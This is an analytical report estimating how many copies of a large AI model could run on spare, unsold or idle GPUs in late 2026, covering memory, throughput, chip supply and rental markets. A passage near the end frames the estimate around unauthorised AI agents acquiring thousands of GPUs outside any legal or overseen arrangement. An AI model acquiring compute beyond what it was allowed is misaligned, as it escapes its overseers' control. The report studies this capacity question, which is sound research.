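Operators can fit more copies by storing each number in fewer bits, though this may reduce output quality. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that Kimi K2.6, an earlier Kimi model with one trillion parameters, uses four bits (half a byte) for each weight and one byte for each number in the cache. The weights then need 500 GB and the cache about 35 KB per token. At two bytes per number, the same cache would need 70 KB per token, the figure used in the example.

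With these smaller sizes, the model fits on eight H100s, which can hold 15 copies at the full 262,144 tokens. Eight H200s can hold 68 instead of six. Most of that gain comes from halving the size of the weights, which leaves almost five times as much memory for caches.

Context length matters just as much. This table shows how many copies fit on eight 192 GB B200s, considering only memory:

| Context per copy | 1,000 GB of weights, 70 KB per token | 500 GB of weights, 35 KB per token |
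|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 957 | 3,700 |
| 128,000 tokens | 59 | 231 |
| 262,144 tokens | 29 | 112 |
| 1 million tokens | 7 | 29 |

Coding agents often use long contexts, but usually shorter than 262,144 tokens. In the DeepSeek tests, Quilici and colleagues found a median input of 88,000 tokens per request, but 10% of requests had at least 272,000 and 1% had at least 675,000. Dividing the 43 million tokens that the B300s could cache by the 384 sessions running at the time gives about 112,000 tokens per session. At that length, the B200 group in the example would hold 68 copies with the larger weights, more than twice the 29 in the main case.

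The size of the cache also depends on the model's design. Kimi K2.6 stores a compressed version of the usual data, which saves memory but requires more arithmetic. Some layers of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 store a fixed amount of data no matter how long the context is. For a model with an unpublished design, such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra, an estimator has to guess both the cache size and the number of parameters.

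### How batching raises throughput

A model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes all the new input at once and builds the KV cache. During decode, it produces the output one token at a time. Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, while the speed of reading the weights and the cache from memory usually limits decode.

Serving one request at a time leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model with 1.6 TB of weights on 20 H100s. For each token, the arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds but reading the weights takes 27 milliseconds, so the chips use about 0.2% of their arithmetic capacity.

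Operators avoid this waste by batching, or processing many requests together. Epoch AI calculates the effect for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request. In theory, the rack would finish one request in about 0.87 seconds. It would finish 870 requests together in only about 1.3 seconds, because it also works on one batch's input while it produces another's output.

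Beyond about 870 requests, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and adding more requests slows each one without increasing total output. With 25,000 tokens of input, the rack reaches this point at 130 requests, because the arithmetic grows faster than the amount of data to read as the context gets longer.

### Applying a throughput limit

Real systems fall short of these theoretical speeds. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, the previous version, on Nvidia GPUs. The best fit came from assuming that the chips achieved 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with an extra delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The low bandwidth figure also accounts for the time the GPUs spend exchanging data with each other.

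These figures give a rough throughput limit for the example with 1,000 GB of weights. Eight B200s have a combined memory bandwidth of 64 TB per second, so at 30% of that they would read 19.2 TB per second. With 29 copies running, each step reads 1,000 GB of weights and 532 GB of caches, which takes about 80 milliseconds, or 85 with the extra delay. If each copy generated one token per step, it would produce about 12 tokens a second.

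Most large providers probably speed this up with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. Epoch AI finds that the best methods triple decode throughput at a given batch size. Each of the 29 copies would then produce about 35 tokens a second, which is also the minimum speed Epoch AI assumes users will accept. At that speed, memory and throughput both limit the B200 group to 29 copies.

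Eight H200s could run six copies at about 30 tokens a second each. If each copy had to produce at least 35, they couldn't run any, because reading the weights alone would take too long. Eight B300s have the same bandwidth as eight B200s but more memory. They could run 71 copies at about 24 tokens a second each, or 29 copies at 35.

A count of copies therefore needs a stated speed. The 71 slower copies would produce about 1,700 tokens a second in total and the 29 faster ones about 1,000, so the slower copies would get more done overall, but each would take longer to finish a given task. The calculation is somewhat optimistic because it ignores the computation needed to read new input.

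With short contexts, throughput can limit the number of copies far more than memory does. After correcting for real-world performance, Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 produces about 400,000 tokens a second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input. At 35 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for about 11,400 copies, or 159 per GPU. At the same rate per GPU, eight B200s could run about 1,270 copies, about a third of the 3,700 that would fit in memory.

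### New input and cached input

Epoch AI also estimates the combined output of the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Dividing its totals by the number of GPUs, and then by 35 tokens a second, gives the number of copies per GPU:

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Total output per second | Output per GPU per second | Copies per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens | 5,900 tokens | 170 |
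| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens | 1,800 tokens | 50 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens | 150 tokens | 4 |

The last row is too pessimistic for most agent work. It assumes that the model processes all 128,000 input tokens from scratch to produce 1,000 tokens of output. Agents often have contexts of that length, but they seldom need to reprocess all of it. A coding agent that has just run a test, for example, usually adds the result to a long conversation, and the GPUs still have most of that conversation in the KV cache.

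Usage data suggest this reuse is very common. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of agent tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, come from cached prompts. It also cites a call-centre consultancy where 96% of the input to Claude Code agents was earlier conversation being reread. An estimate of four copies per GPU is therefore probably much too low for agents with long contexts, if the operator has enough memory to keep their caches.

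### Why a few GPUs run a large model badly

A group of GPUs that barely fits the weights has little memory left for caches, so few copies can share each reading of the weights. Adding GPUs to the group raises the number of copies more than proportionally. In the main example, two separate groups of eight H200s would run 12 copies in total, because each group stores its own 1,000 GB of weights. One linked group of 16 would store the weights once and have 1,256 GB left, enough for 68 copies.

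Those 68 copies would fit in memory, but the slower links between servers might make the copies too slow to be useful. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks largely avoid this problem. A GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of memory, so it could store the weights once and hold the caches of 675 copies. Nine separate servers with eight B200s each, also 72 GPUs, would hold only 261 copies. At Epoch AI's 30% bandwidth, each of the rack's 675 copies would generate about 36 tokens a second.

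How spare GPUs are grouped therefore affects both the share of GPUs that can run the model at all and the number of copies per GPU. Someone who rents nine free servers in nine cities might run fewer than half as many copies as someone who rents one free rack.

Software can also prevent a group of GPUs from working well. When Quilici and colleagues ran Kimi K3 on B200s, they had to spread it over more than one server. One way to do that is pipeline parallelism, which assigns different layers of the model to different GPUs. Until shortly before their August 2026 report, the serving software couldn't combine this with speculative decoding, and performance was very poor. Software updates can increase the number of copies the same GPUs can run, so published results go out of date quickly.

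### Agents that wait for tools

While an agent waits for a tool or a reply, its share of the throughput can go to other agents. Suppose the eight B300s in the example serve agents that work 40% of the time. Memory allows 71 agents to stay open, and about 28 of them will be working at a typical moment. That is just under the 29 copies that the group can run at 35 tokens a second. If more than 29 work at once, they all slow down a little.

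The caches of waiting agents still take up memory. Eight B200s could keep only 29 such agents open, with about 12 working at a typical moment, leaving much of the GPUs' throughput unused. One solution is to move the caches of waiting agents to the server's ordinary memory, which is slower but cheaper, and bring them back when needed.

Quilici and colleagues measured how much of the context DeepSeek V4 Pro needed came from the GPUs' fast memory and how much came from ordinary memory. With 384 agent sessions on eight B300s, fast memory supplied 91% and ordinary memory just over 1%. With 196 sessions on eight B200s, fast memory supplied only 73% and ordinary memory nearly 20%. On H200s, which have less fast memory than either, relying on ordinary memory caused unreasonable delays as the number of users grew.

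If a cache is missing or in the wrong place, the model has to process the context again. In one GB200 test with a different model, MiniMax M3, each GPU kept the caches of its own sessions. Some sessions resumed on a different GPU, which then had to recompute up to 300,000 tokens. The model therefore reused only 28.8% of its context, when it could in theory have reused 96.0%. Estimates based on memory capacity alone may therefore overstate how many agents the GPUs can support.

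### Measured numbers of agents

The AgentX loads work out to 48 sessions per B300 and about 25 per B200. These are the loads in particular tests, not the maximum the chips could serve. The sessions also include pauses, so fewer copies were working at any moment.

AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the research company Artificial Analysis, directly measures the largest number of agents a system can serve while meeting targets for output speed and for the delay before the first token. According to the *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the benchmark replays coding sessions with tool use and varying context lengths, and keeps every simulated agent active throughout the test.

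Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GPU for a GB300 rack and 1.4 for H200s. The test used DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NVIDIA. A full rack could therefore serve about 4,100 agents and an eight-GPU H200 server about 11. These figures support the view that four copies per GPU is too low for modern chips, although the contexts and speed targets differ from those in Epoch AI's calculation.

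Per GPU, the GB300 served 41 times as many agents as the H200, a much larger gap than their difference in computing power. Part of the reason is probably that DeepSeek V4 Pro leaves very little room for caches on an H200 server. A smaller model would leave more room and narrow the gap.

NVIDIA's figures fit that explanation. On AgentX, it reports that a GB300 delivers up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of an H200 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times for the larger Kimi K3. NVIDIA benefits when its newest chips look much better than its old ones, and "up to" means that it chose the most favourable point. Quilici and colleagues say software developers haven't concentrated on making Kimi K3 run well on Hopper chips, so some of the 80-fold gap may come from unoptimised software.

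### The Inference Performance Index

Because the differences between models are so large, no single ratio converts one chip into another. But an estimate for a mixed fleet needs a common unit, and H100-equivalents count only peak computing power. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, written for Epoch AI, Li (November 2026) proposed an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

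The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs agents. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a Russian news report on the research, each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. This is close to the main example above and much more realistic for agents than assuming that the model reads the whole context from scratch.

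By this measure, a GB300 can do eight times as much work as an H200. The gap in AA-AgentPerf was 41-fold, but that benchmark tested one large model that was particularly ill-suited to the H200, while the index is calculated for a standard workload.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to Epoch AI's chip sales data. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's total capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while its peak 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The 90% range for the 4.6-fold growth is 4.2 to 5.1, which includes uncertainty about how many chips of each type were sold but not about how accurately the index describes real workloads.

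Blackwell chips explain most of the difference. The Russian report gives them about 73% of the world's agent capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of its peak computing power. Per unit of peak computing power, Blackwell chips therefore had about 2.7 times the agent capacity of other chips, on average. Two fleets with a million H100-equivalents each could run very different numbers of copies if one used GB300s and the other H200s.

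Li's team also checked the index against Kimi K3 on GB300s, and the actual throughput was about half the modelled figure. For a model of that kind, the number of copies calculated from the index is probably about double the real number. The error matters less for the growth rate, because the total would still have grown 4.6-fold if every chip reached half its modelled throughput. But a single check can't show whether older chips fall short by the same proportion, and better software could close some of the gap.

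The same problem affects any estimate of how many agents the world's supply of chips could run. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), for example, starts with HBM shipments and converts them into GB300-equivalents.

Epoch AI expects agent capacity to grow more slowly. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. The next generation of chips also brings a smaller improvement, modelled at about 2.2 times per GPU from the GB300 to the VR200, the first Rubin chip. NVIDIA advertises up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt for Rubin, but only when each user receives 160 tokens a second. That figure may mostly reflect how few users a GB300 can serve at that speed, so it is a poor guide to how many ordinary agents a Rubin chip could run.

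## How quickly capacity can be taken from other uses or newly built

The number of spare GPUs limits how many copies someone can start today. That limit changes over weeks and months as owners reassign GPUs, contracts end and factories ship more chips. If the 2026 sales trend held, ten days of new chips would equal the 0.9 million H100-equivalents that may be in short-term rental at the end of the year. Most new chips have a customer before they leave the factory, so how long a buyer waits depends on who the buyer is and what they can offer.

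### Moving GPUs within one company

Only a company that already controls a fleet of GPUs can use the fastest method, which is to move them from training to inference. The company saves the state of the training run, stops it and loads a finished model onto the same machines. Loading took Microsoft between 10 minutes and two hours, so the whole change can take less than a day. DeepSeek switched servers between customer use and research every night.

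Diverting a tenth of the capacity that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would have freed about 174,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of the half million then in short-term rental worldwide. But GPUs taken from training may not be the best ones for running copies. SemiAnalysis reports that H100s can still give the best value for training, while the largest models run best on racks such as the GB300. A company that frees its older chips may therefore run far fewer copies per chip than it could on newer ones.

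A company can also free GPUs by rationing its customers' usage, as Anthropic did in spring 2026. It cut quotas at peak hours and gave customers incentives to work at other times, according to Epoch AI. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) describes "aggressive rate caps" and a move to charging by usage.

On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would rent a large cluster from SpaceX, which now runs xAI's data centres. The same day, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool and stopped reducing them at peak hours for two groups of subscribers. This is good evidence that a shortage of GPUs had kept the limits low, but it doesn't show how many GPUs the limits had saved, because Anthropic also credited other recent computing deals.

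Tightening such limits again would free GPUs almost at once, at the expense of customers' work.

### How Anthropic got 220,000 GPUs in a month

The SpaceX deal is the clearest public example of a large cluster changing users quickly. Anthropic expected to get all of Colossus 1, with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, within the month. The agreements also cover part of Colossus 2, for a total of about 325,000 GPUs, according to the SpaceX share prospectus cited in Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee while the capacity was building up in May and June, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2026). For 325,000 GPUs, the full price is about $5.27 per GPU-hour.

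SpaceX could move this fast because it could run its own work elsewhere. It shifted training to Colossus 2, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, and described the deal as a way to earn money from "unused" capacity. So some of the GPUs were probably idle and others were running work that could be moved, but SpaceX didn't give separate numbers.

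Colossus 1 was also less useful to SpaceX than one would expect from its size. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. Those problems matter much less for inference than for training on one giant system, because each copy of a model needs only its own group of linked GPUs.

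Either Anthropic or SpaceX may end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can reclaim the GPUs for its own models. SpaceX acknowledged in the prospectus that it has to balance its customer's needs against its own training.

### Reclaiming GPUs and outbidding their users

Providers can take back spot GPUs even faster, with 30 seconds to two minutes' notice. This helps a newcomer only if the provider then rents out the same GPUs on other terms. Nobody seems to have published what share of short-term rental is spot capacity. If it were a quarter, providers worldwide could reclaim about 225,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

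Outbidding an on-demand customer takes longer, because the customer can stay as long as it pays the posted price. Contract customers are even better protected, since a newcomer usually has to wait until the contract ends or persuade them to sublet.

The newcomer also has to offer more than the GPUs are worth to their present user. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools can return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before users gave up their machines. The firm's estimate relies on its own experience with coding agents, but renewal prices give it some support. In early 2026, customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. Observer reported that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that by November some customers were paying up to twice their original rate to keep Hopper GPUs.

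Some providers also hold back capacity. CoreWeave's chief executive said in November that the company could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers but was choosing not to, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast*. He didn't say how many GPUs this involved. A high enough offer might free some of them quickly, but they wouldn't show up in a request test.

More GPUs became available late in the year. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" in the weeks before the article was published. Some came from sublets and some from the Asian data centres that had lost Chinese customers. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reports that the American rule that led to the Asian offers took effect on 19 November and gave operators 90 days to comply. More of this capacity could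 therefore reach the market until mid-February 2027. Mint names no confirmed buyers for the surplus GPUs.

### Waiting for contracts to end

The renewal rate affects how many GPUs become available more than the number of contracts that end does. Suppose customers hold a million GPUs on two-year contracts whose end dates are spread evenly, so that contracts on about 42,000 GPUs end each month. If customers renew 90% of those, only about 4,000 GPUs become available each month, but if they renew half, 21,000 do.

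In early 2026, contract renewals kept the supply of GPUs very low, partly because AI laboratories were keeping their older clusters. Most of the providers SemiAnalysis asked had no Hopper GPUs coming off contract.

A possible exception appeared in November, when SemiAnalysis told clients that Anthropic might not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s and that SpaceX was already offering them to others for early 2027. In *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, Parekh (2026) treats this as an early sign of a glut. According to IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力*, Anthropic executives had told analysts that the agreement with SpaceX wouldn't continue past the second quarter of 2027.

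There are reasons to doubt a glut. Neither company has confirmed the plan, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt*, and Elon Musk says that Anthropic will very probably stay and that it wants another 10 gigawatts. SpaceX cut its prices for small Blackwell clusters, but analysts at New Street Research think the cut only brought those prices close to what its largest customers already paid.

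Even if Anthropic does leave, 50,000 H200s would add a modest number of copies. In the AA-AgentPerf test, H200s served 1.4 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents per GPU, so 50,000 could serve about 70,000 agents. The same number of GB300s could serve nearly 2.9 million. Renting all 50,000 H200s at the asking price of $5 per GPU per hour would cost about $2.2 billion a year.

### Ordering new chips

A buyer who can't rent enough GPUs can order new ones, but other buyers have usually ordered first. In the spring of 2026, for example, new Blackwell clusters wouldn't be ready until June or July, and customers were already reserving most of them.

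By late November 2026, the wait was 26 to 40 weeks for new B300 orders and 14 to 26 weeks for new GB300 orders. *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) takes these figures from Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, via TrendForce. A B300 ordered on 1 December would arrive between early June and early September 2027, and the owner would need several more weeks to install it.

The quoted waits may be too short. eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays* reports that customers who ordered in the previous six months might not receive their servers until the second or third quarter of 2027. Those who ordered at the start of that period would wait more than 40 weeks. Deliveries already scheduled are mostly on time, so the delays affect newcomers much more than companies that ordered early.

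There can be a long queue for new chips even while capacity goes unsold, because buyers order what they expect to need months later. Somebody who needs B300s urgently could skip Nvidia's queue by buying some of those for sale in Asia, but would still need a building with power to run them.

### What limits the supply of chips

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers join them through advanced packaging, of which the main version is CoWoS, from the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies.

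Those shares suggest that HBM and packaging limited AI chip production that year. An AI chip company could in principle obtain more logic dies by outbidding the makers of other products. It couldn't do the same for HBM or CoWoS packaging, because AI chips already used almost all of both, so increasing the supply required new production lines. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later.

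Manufacturing adds a delay even when every part is available. Factories make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package the chip about eight weeks before it ships. The shortest wait for a GB300 is 14 weeks, so chips delivered that quickly were probably already in production when the customer ordered them.

The shortage may have spread to more components since 2025. SemiAnalysis's list of shortages in 2026 included TSMC's 3-nanometre logic wafers as well as memory. In November, Kress said Nvidia was trying to secure wafers, packaging and substrates (the bases on which chips sit), according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. Nvidia had raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly through long-term agreements for memory.

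Such agreements favor the largest companies. The New Indian Express reports that TrendForce expects memory to stay scarce through 2027, and that smaller cloud providers have less bargaining power and may pay more.

Supply is still growing quickly. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate from June that AI chip shipments would rise 43%, from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. But Nvidia has indicated that production could fall about $100 billion short of customer demand in 2027, according to *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia benefits when customers fear a shortage, so its forecast is weaker evidence than the delivery times.

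### What limits the supply of data centres

Chips also need buildings, electricity and cooling. CoreWeave had over 1.7 gigawatts of active power in September 2026, twice what it had at the start of the year, and contracts for over 4.6 gigawatts. It added more than 200 megawatts in the third quarter, enough for about 96,000 GB300s. At that rate, it would need about three and a half years to bring the rest of its contracted power into use. It may well go faster, because its chief executive says almost all of its power is already online or has permits.

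Even the largest buyers wait for new sites. By May 2026, Anthropic had a 5-gigawatt agreement with Google and Broadcom, but the first of that capacity won't open until 2027, at least eight months after Anthropic announced the agreement. A separate agreement with Amazon was due to provide nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026.

A lack of money can also delay new capacity. Kress said that many neoclouds and AI laboratories were growing faster than their finances could support. Nvidia has made $32 billion of commitments connected with neocloud deals, but it can reduce or cancel some of them if its partners don't raise enough money or install the equipment in time.

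### Whether new capacity will stay spare

New GPUs increase spare capacity only if customers don't use them first. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4 times a year, or doubling roughly every seven months. Its rough measures of demand, such as the number of tokens Google processes, were growing about tenfold a year. If customers used half of all capacity today and both trends continued, they would use all of it in less than eight months.

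Epoch AI also compared current supply and demand. It estimated that demand would be 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta and Apple reportedly do. The Blackwell GPUs sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second with short inputs, but only 500 million with the longest. This suggests a shortage mainly for agents with long contexts.

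That shortage is probably smaller than it appears, because the 500 million figure doesn't account for the context that agents reuse. Demand is also hard to measure, because a token from a small model takes much less computing than one from a large model, and Epoch AI notes that its demand figures don't separate the two.

Supply could also grow faster than 3.4-fold. Epoch AI finds that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, which helps most with long contexts. However, some of those chips may wait for a building or never enter service.

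Prices since May fit parts of the forecast. Epoch AI expected tokens from large models to become more expensive, but Kress said in November that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May. Her figure doesn't separate large models from small ones, and cheaper small models were also part of the forecast. GPU rents rose for most of that period, as they would in a shortage, then fell in November. Ornn's B300 index ended the month 24% below its mid-October level. A few weeks of lower rents could reflect the rush of GPUs from Asia, so they are weak evidence that supply has caught up with demand.

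### Three actors with different options

Suppose a large AI laboratory and a wealthy outside buyer each want 100,000 GB300s on 1 December 2026. If the laboratory already has enough of them, it can start reassigning its own GPUs that day. It needs nobody else's permission, but it has to stop some research or turn away customers. It can keep using the GPUs this way for months, since it already has the power, buildings and staff.

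The outside buyer can't find 100,000 free GB300s in any public offer. If it orders them from Nvidia, they should arrive between early March and June 2027 at the quoted waits, or later if an order this large goes to the back of the queue. They would need about 208 megawatts of power, roughly what CoreWeave added in a quarter. The buyer could start sooner with a mix of sublets, Asian capacity and older GPUs, but it would run fewer copies of the model per chip and have many separate contracts to manage.

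Anthropic got more than twice that many GPUs within weeks, so a rich buyer can sometimes avoid the wait. But Anthropic was already a large AI company, and it needed an owner with a huge cluster to spare. How quickly a buyer can get GPUs this way depends heavily on whether one or two owners want to give up a cluster at that moment.

An actor without legal standing can't sign a lease, borrow against future income or take a supplier to court, so it can't lawfully use the long contracts and chip orders that provide most large clusters. In 2024, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, disagreed about whether unauthorised AI agents would obtain more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. If sales followed the trend, 10,000 would be about 0.02% of the stock in operation at the end of 2026, so the worldwide number of GPUs doesn't settle their disagreement.

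## Working out an estimate from start to finish

Suppose a buyer has already found 100,000 spare B200s, in 12,500 complete servers of eight. This case leaves out the most uncertain inputs, so it is useful for checking the arithmetic. Each server can run 29 copies of the trillion-parameter model used earlier, with 262,144 tokens of context per copy and about 35 tokens of output a second, for a total of 362,500 copies. At $5 per GPU-hour, the GPUs cost $12 million a day, or about $33 a day for each copy.

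Less favourable assumptions about memory reduce the total a lot. If each B200 has 180 GB instead of 192, and software uses a tenth of that, a group holds only 16 copies. The same $12 million a day then pays for 200,000 copies.

If the 100,000 GPUs are split into unlinked groups of fewer than eight, the model can't run on them in this configuration, and the total is zero. Six B200s have enough memory for the weights and 8 copies, and seven have enough for the weights and 18 copies, but only if the serving software can divide the model across that number of GPUs. Five B200s can't hold the weights.

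### Copies per H100-equivalent

The fleet estimates are in H100-equivalents, so the number of copies has to be calculated per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI bases this unit on peak 8-bit speed, and by Nvidia's specifications a B200 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Eight B200s running 29 copies therefore average 3.6 copies per GPU, or 1.6 per H100-equivalent.

The chips for rent include other types besides Blackwell. In mid-2026 the Blackwell family made up about half of the world's peak computing power, which gives 0.8 copies per H100-equivalent if no other chip can run the model. But some other chips can run it. On Li's index, Blackwell chips had about 73% of the world's capacity for running agents, and *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives another 14% to Google's TPU v7. Scaling up from 73% to the whole fleet raises the 0.8 to 1.1, which the middle estimate rounds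 to one copy per H100-equivalent.

The low value is 0.4, which assumes 16 copies per group of eight B200s and none on other chips. The high value is 4, which assumes that B200s and H100s each supply half of the fleet's computing power. It also assumes that the model uses half a byte per weight and one byte per cache value, so 112 copies fit on eight B200s and 15 on eight H100s. All three values assume that the rented chips resemble the world's stock, which is a guess.

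### Unsold GPUs in late 2026

The pool here is the earlier guess for the short-term rental segment, 0.9 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 0.1 to 2.9 million.

The unsold share is also a guess. The nearest measurement is Ornn's figure for the A100, which was 10% unsold in September. The share for newer chips was probably lower, and the market for older ones also tightened. According to Gulf News, CoreWeave reported that rents for its Ampere (the A100's generation) and Hopper chips had risen by 30–50% in one quarter. The middle value is therefore 5%.

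Some sellers suggest that the share is close to zero. Kress told investors in November that customers were fully using the Nvidia computing capacity at hyperscalers and neoclouds, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. She probably meant that customers had rented all of it, not that every GPU was busy. CoreWeave's chief executive claimed that qualified demand was ten times the company's available capacity through 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave Says Demand Is Outstripping Capacity*. Nebius's head of sales said that an October auction had shown the price per megawatt still rising, according to 고's *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*.

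All three companies benefit if customers expect a shortage, but the rent increases make their claims more believable. The low value is 1%. The high value is 15%, which allows for the GPUs that Asian providers could no longer rent to Chinese customers but leaves out sublets, which count as idle capacity.

The 50% assembly share is a guess. The low value of 20% is close to the result in *FlexPipe*, where only 22% of requests for a closely linked group received one. The high value of 90% assumes that providers mostly rent out complete servers.

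### Unsold GPUs in a slack market

This case keeps the late-2026 pool but assumes demand is as weak as it was in mid-2025, when providers were competing on price. In SemiAnalysis' records, the low end of on-demand H100 prices fell from $2.50 an hour in the second quarter of 2025 to $2.00 in August.

Nobody seems to have published the unsold share for that period, so the estimate uses a middle guess of 25%, with a range of 10% to 40%. The middle guess is close to the 26% of listed A100s that were unrented in March 2026. The assembly share is probably higher in a slack market because whole servers and clusters stand empty, so the middle guess for it is 70%, with a range of 40% to 95%.

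The actual fleet of mid-2025 had much less spare capacity. Extending the sales trend backward gives about 9 million H100-equivalents in operation at that time, and the same 3% share would put about 300,000 of them in short-term rental. If Blackwell chips supplied a quarter of that computing power, and no other chips could run the model, the unsold GPUs could have run about 21,000 copies. That is close to the middle result for the tight market of late 2026, because the larger and newer fleet in late 2026 makes up for its smaller unsold share.

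### Idle time in a laboratory's own fleet

The third case is an AI lab the size of OpenAI or Anthropic at the end of 2026. It rents most of its GPUs, but its contracts are long enough that it controls them much as an owner would.

The two companies together may have nearly 12 million H100-equivalents by then, so the middle estimate for one company is 6 million, with a range of 4 to 8 million. These figures depend on forecasts that computing power would grow about fourfold in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) puts OpenAI's growth at roughly that rate in both 2024 and 2025, so the forecasts continue an existing trend.

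The estimate uses the earlier results of 2%, 6% and 19% for the share that the laboratory could recover. These are guesses based on DeepSeek's and Microsoft's daily cycles, because no laboratory has published the idle share of its whole fleet. The assembly share is a guess of 80%, with a range of 50% to 95%. It is higher than for an outsider because the laboratory can free whole servers by moving small jobs off them.

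### The three results

| | Unsold, late 2026 | Unsold, slack market | Idle, one laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, in H100-equivalents | 0.9 million (0.1–2.9 million), guess | 0.9 million (0.1–2.9 million), guess | 6 million (4–8 million), forecast |
| Spare share | 5% (1–15%), guess | 25% (10–40%), guess | 6% (2–19%), guess |
| Assembly share | 50% (20–90%), guess | 70% (40–95%), guess | 80% (50–95%), guess |
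| Copies per H100-equivalent | 1 (0.4–4), calculated from a guessed mix of chips | 1 (0.4–4), same basis | 1 (0.4–4), same basis |
| **Copies, middle estimate** | **22,500** | **157,500** | **288,000** |
| Copies, all inputs low or all high | 80 to 1.6 million | 1,600 to 4.4 million | 16,000 to 5.8 million |
| Copies, likelier range | 1,000 to 200,000 | 12,000 to 1 million | 60,000 to 1.8 million |

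In the late-2026 case, the middle calculation is 900,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 1 = 22,500.

The "all low or all high" row is too wide to be realistic, because four separate guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by their full amounts. The likelier range allows for errors that partly cancel. For the late-2026 case, the middle inputs are 9, 5, 2.5 and 2.5 times the low ones, and multiplying these ratios gives 281. Treating the errors as independent means taking the logarithm of each ratio, adding the squares of the logarithms, and converting the square root of the sum back into a ratio. This gives about 20, and dividing the middle estimate of 22,500 by 20 puts the low end at roughly 1,000. The errors aren't completely independent, since a tight market lowers both the unsold share and the assembly share, so this range is probably a little too narrow.

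The middle estimates suggest that one large laboratory could run more copies on its own idle GPUs than an outsider could run on all the suitable unsold GPUs in the world, even in a slack market. But the laboratory's figure of 288,000 copies is a daily average. If its usage follows a smooth daily cycle, it could run almost none of these extra copies at the busiest time and about 576,000 at the quietest.

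The laboratory could also add about 480,000 copies by moving a tenth of its GPU fleet out of training, but the table excludes those GPUs because they are displaceable.

### Which input matters most

Doubling any one input doubles the result, so the most uncertain input adds the most uncertainty to the estimate. Varying each input across its plausible range, one at a time, shows where better evidence would help most.

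| Input varied from low to high | Copies on unsold GPUs, late 2026 | Copies in one laboratory's idle time |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | 2,500 to 72,500 | 192,000 to 384,000 |
| Spare share | 4,500 to 67,500 | 96,000 to 912,000 |
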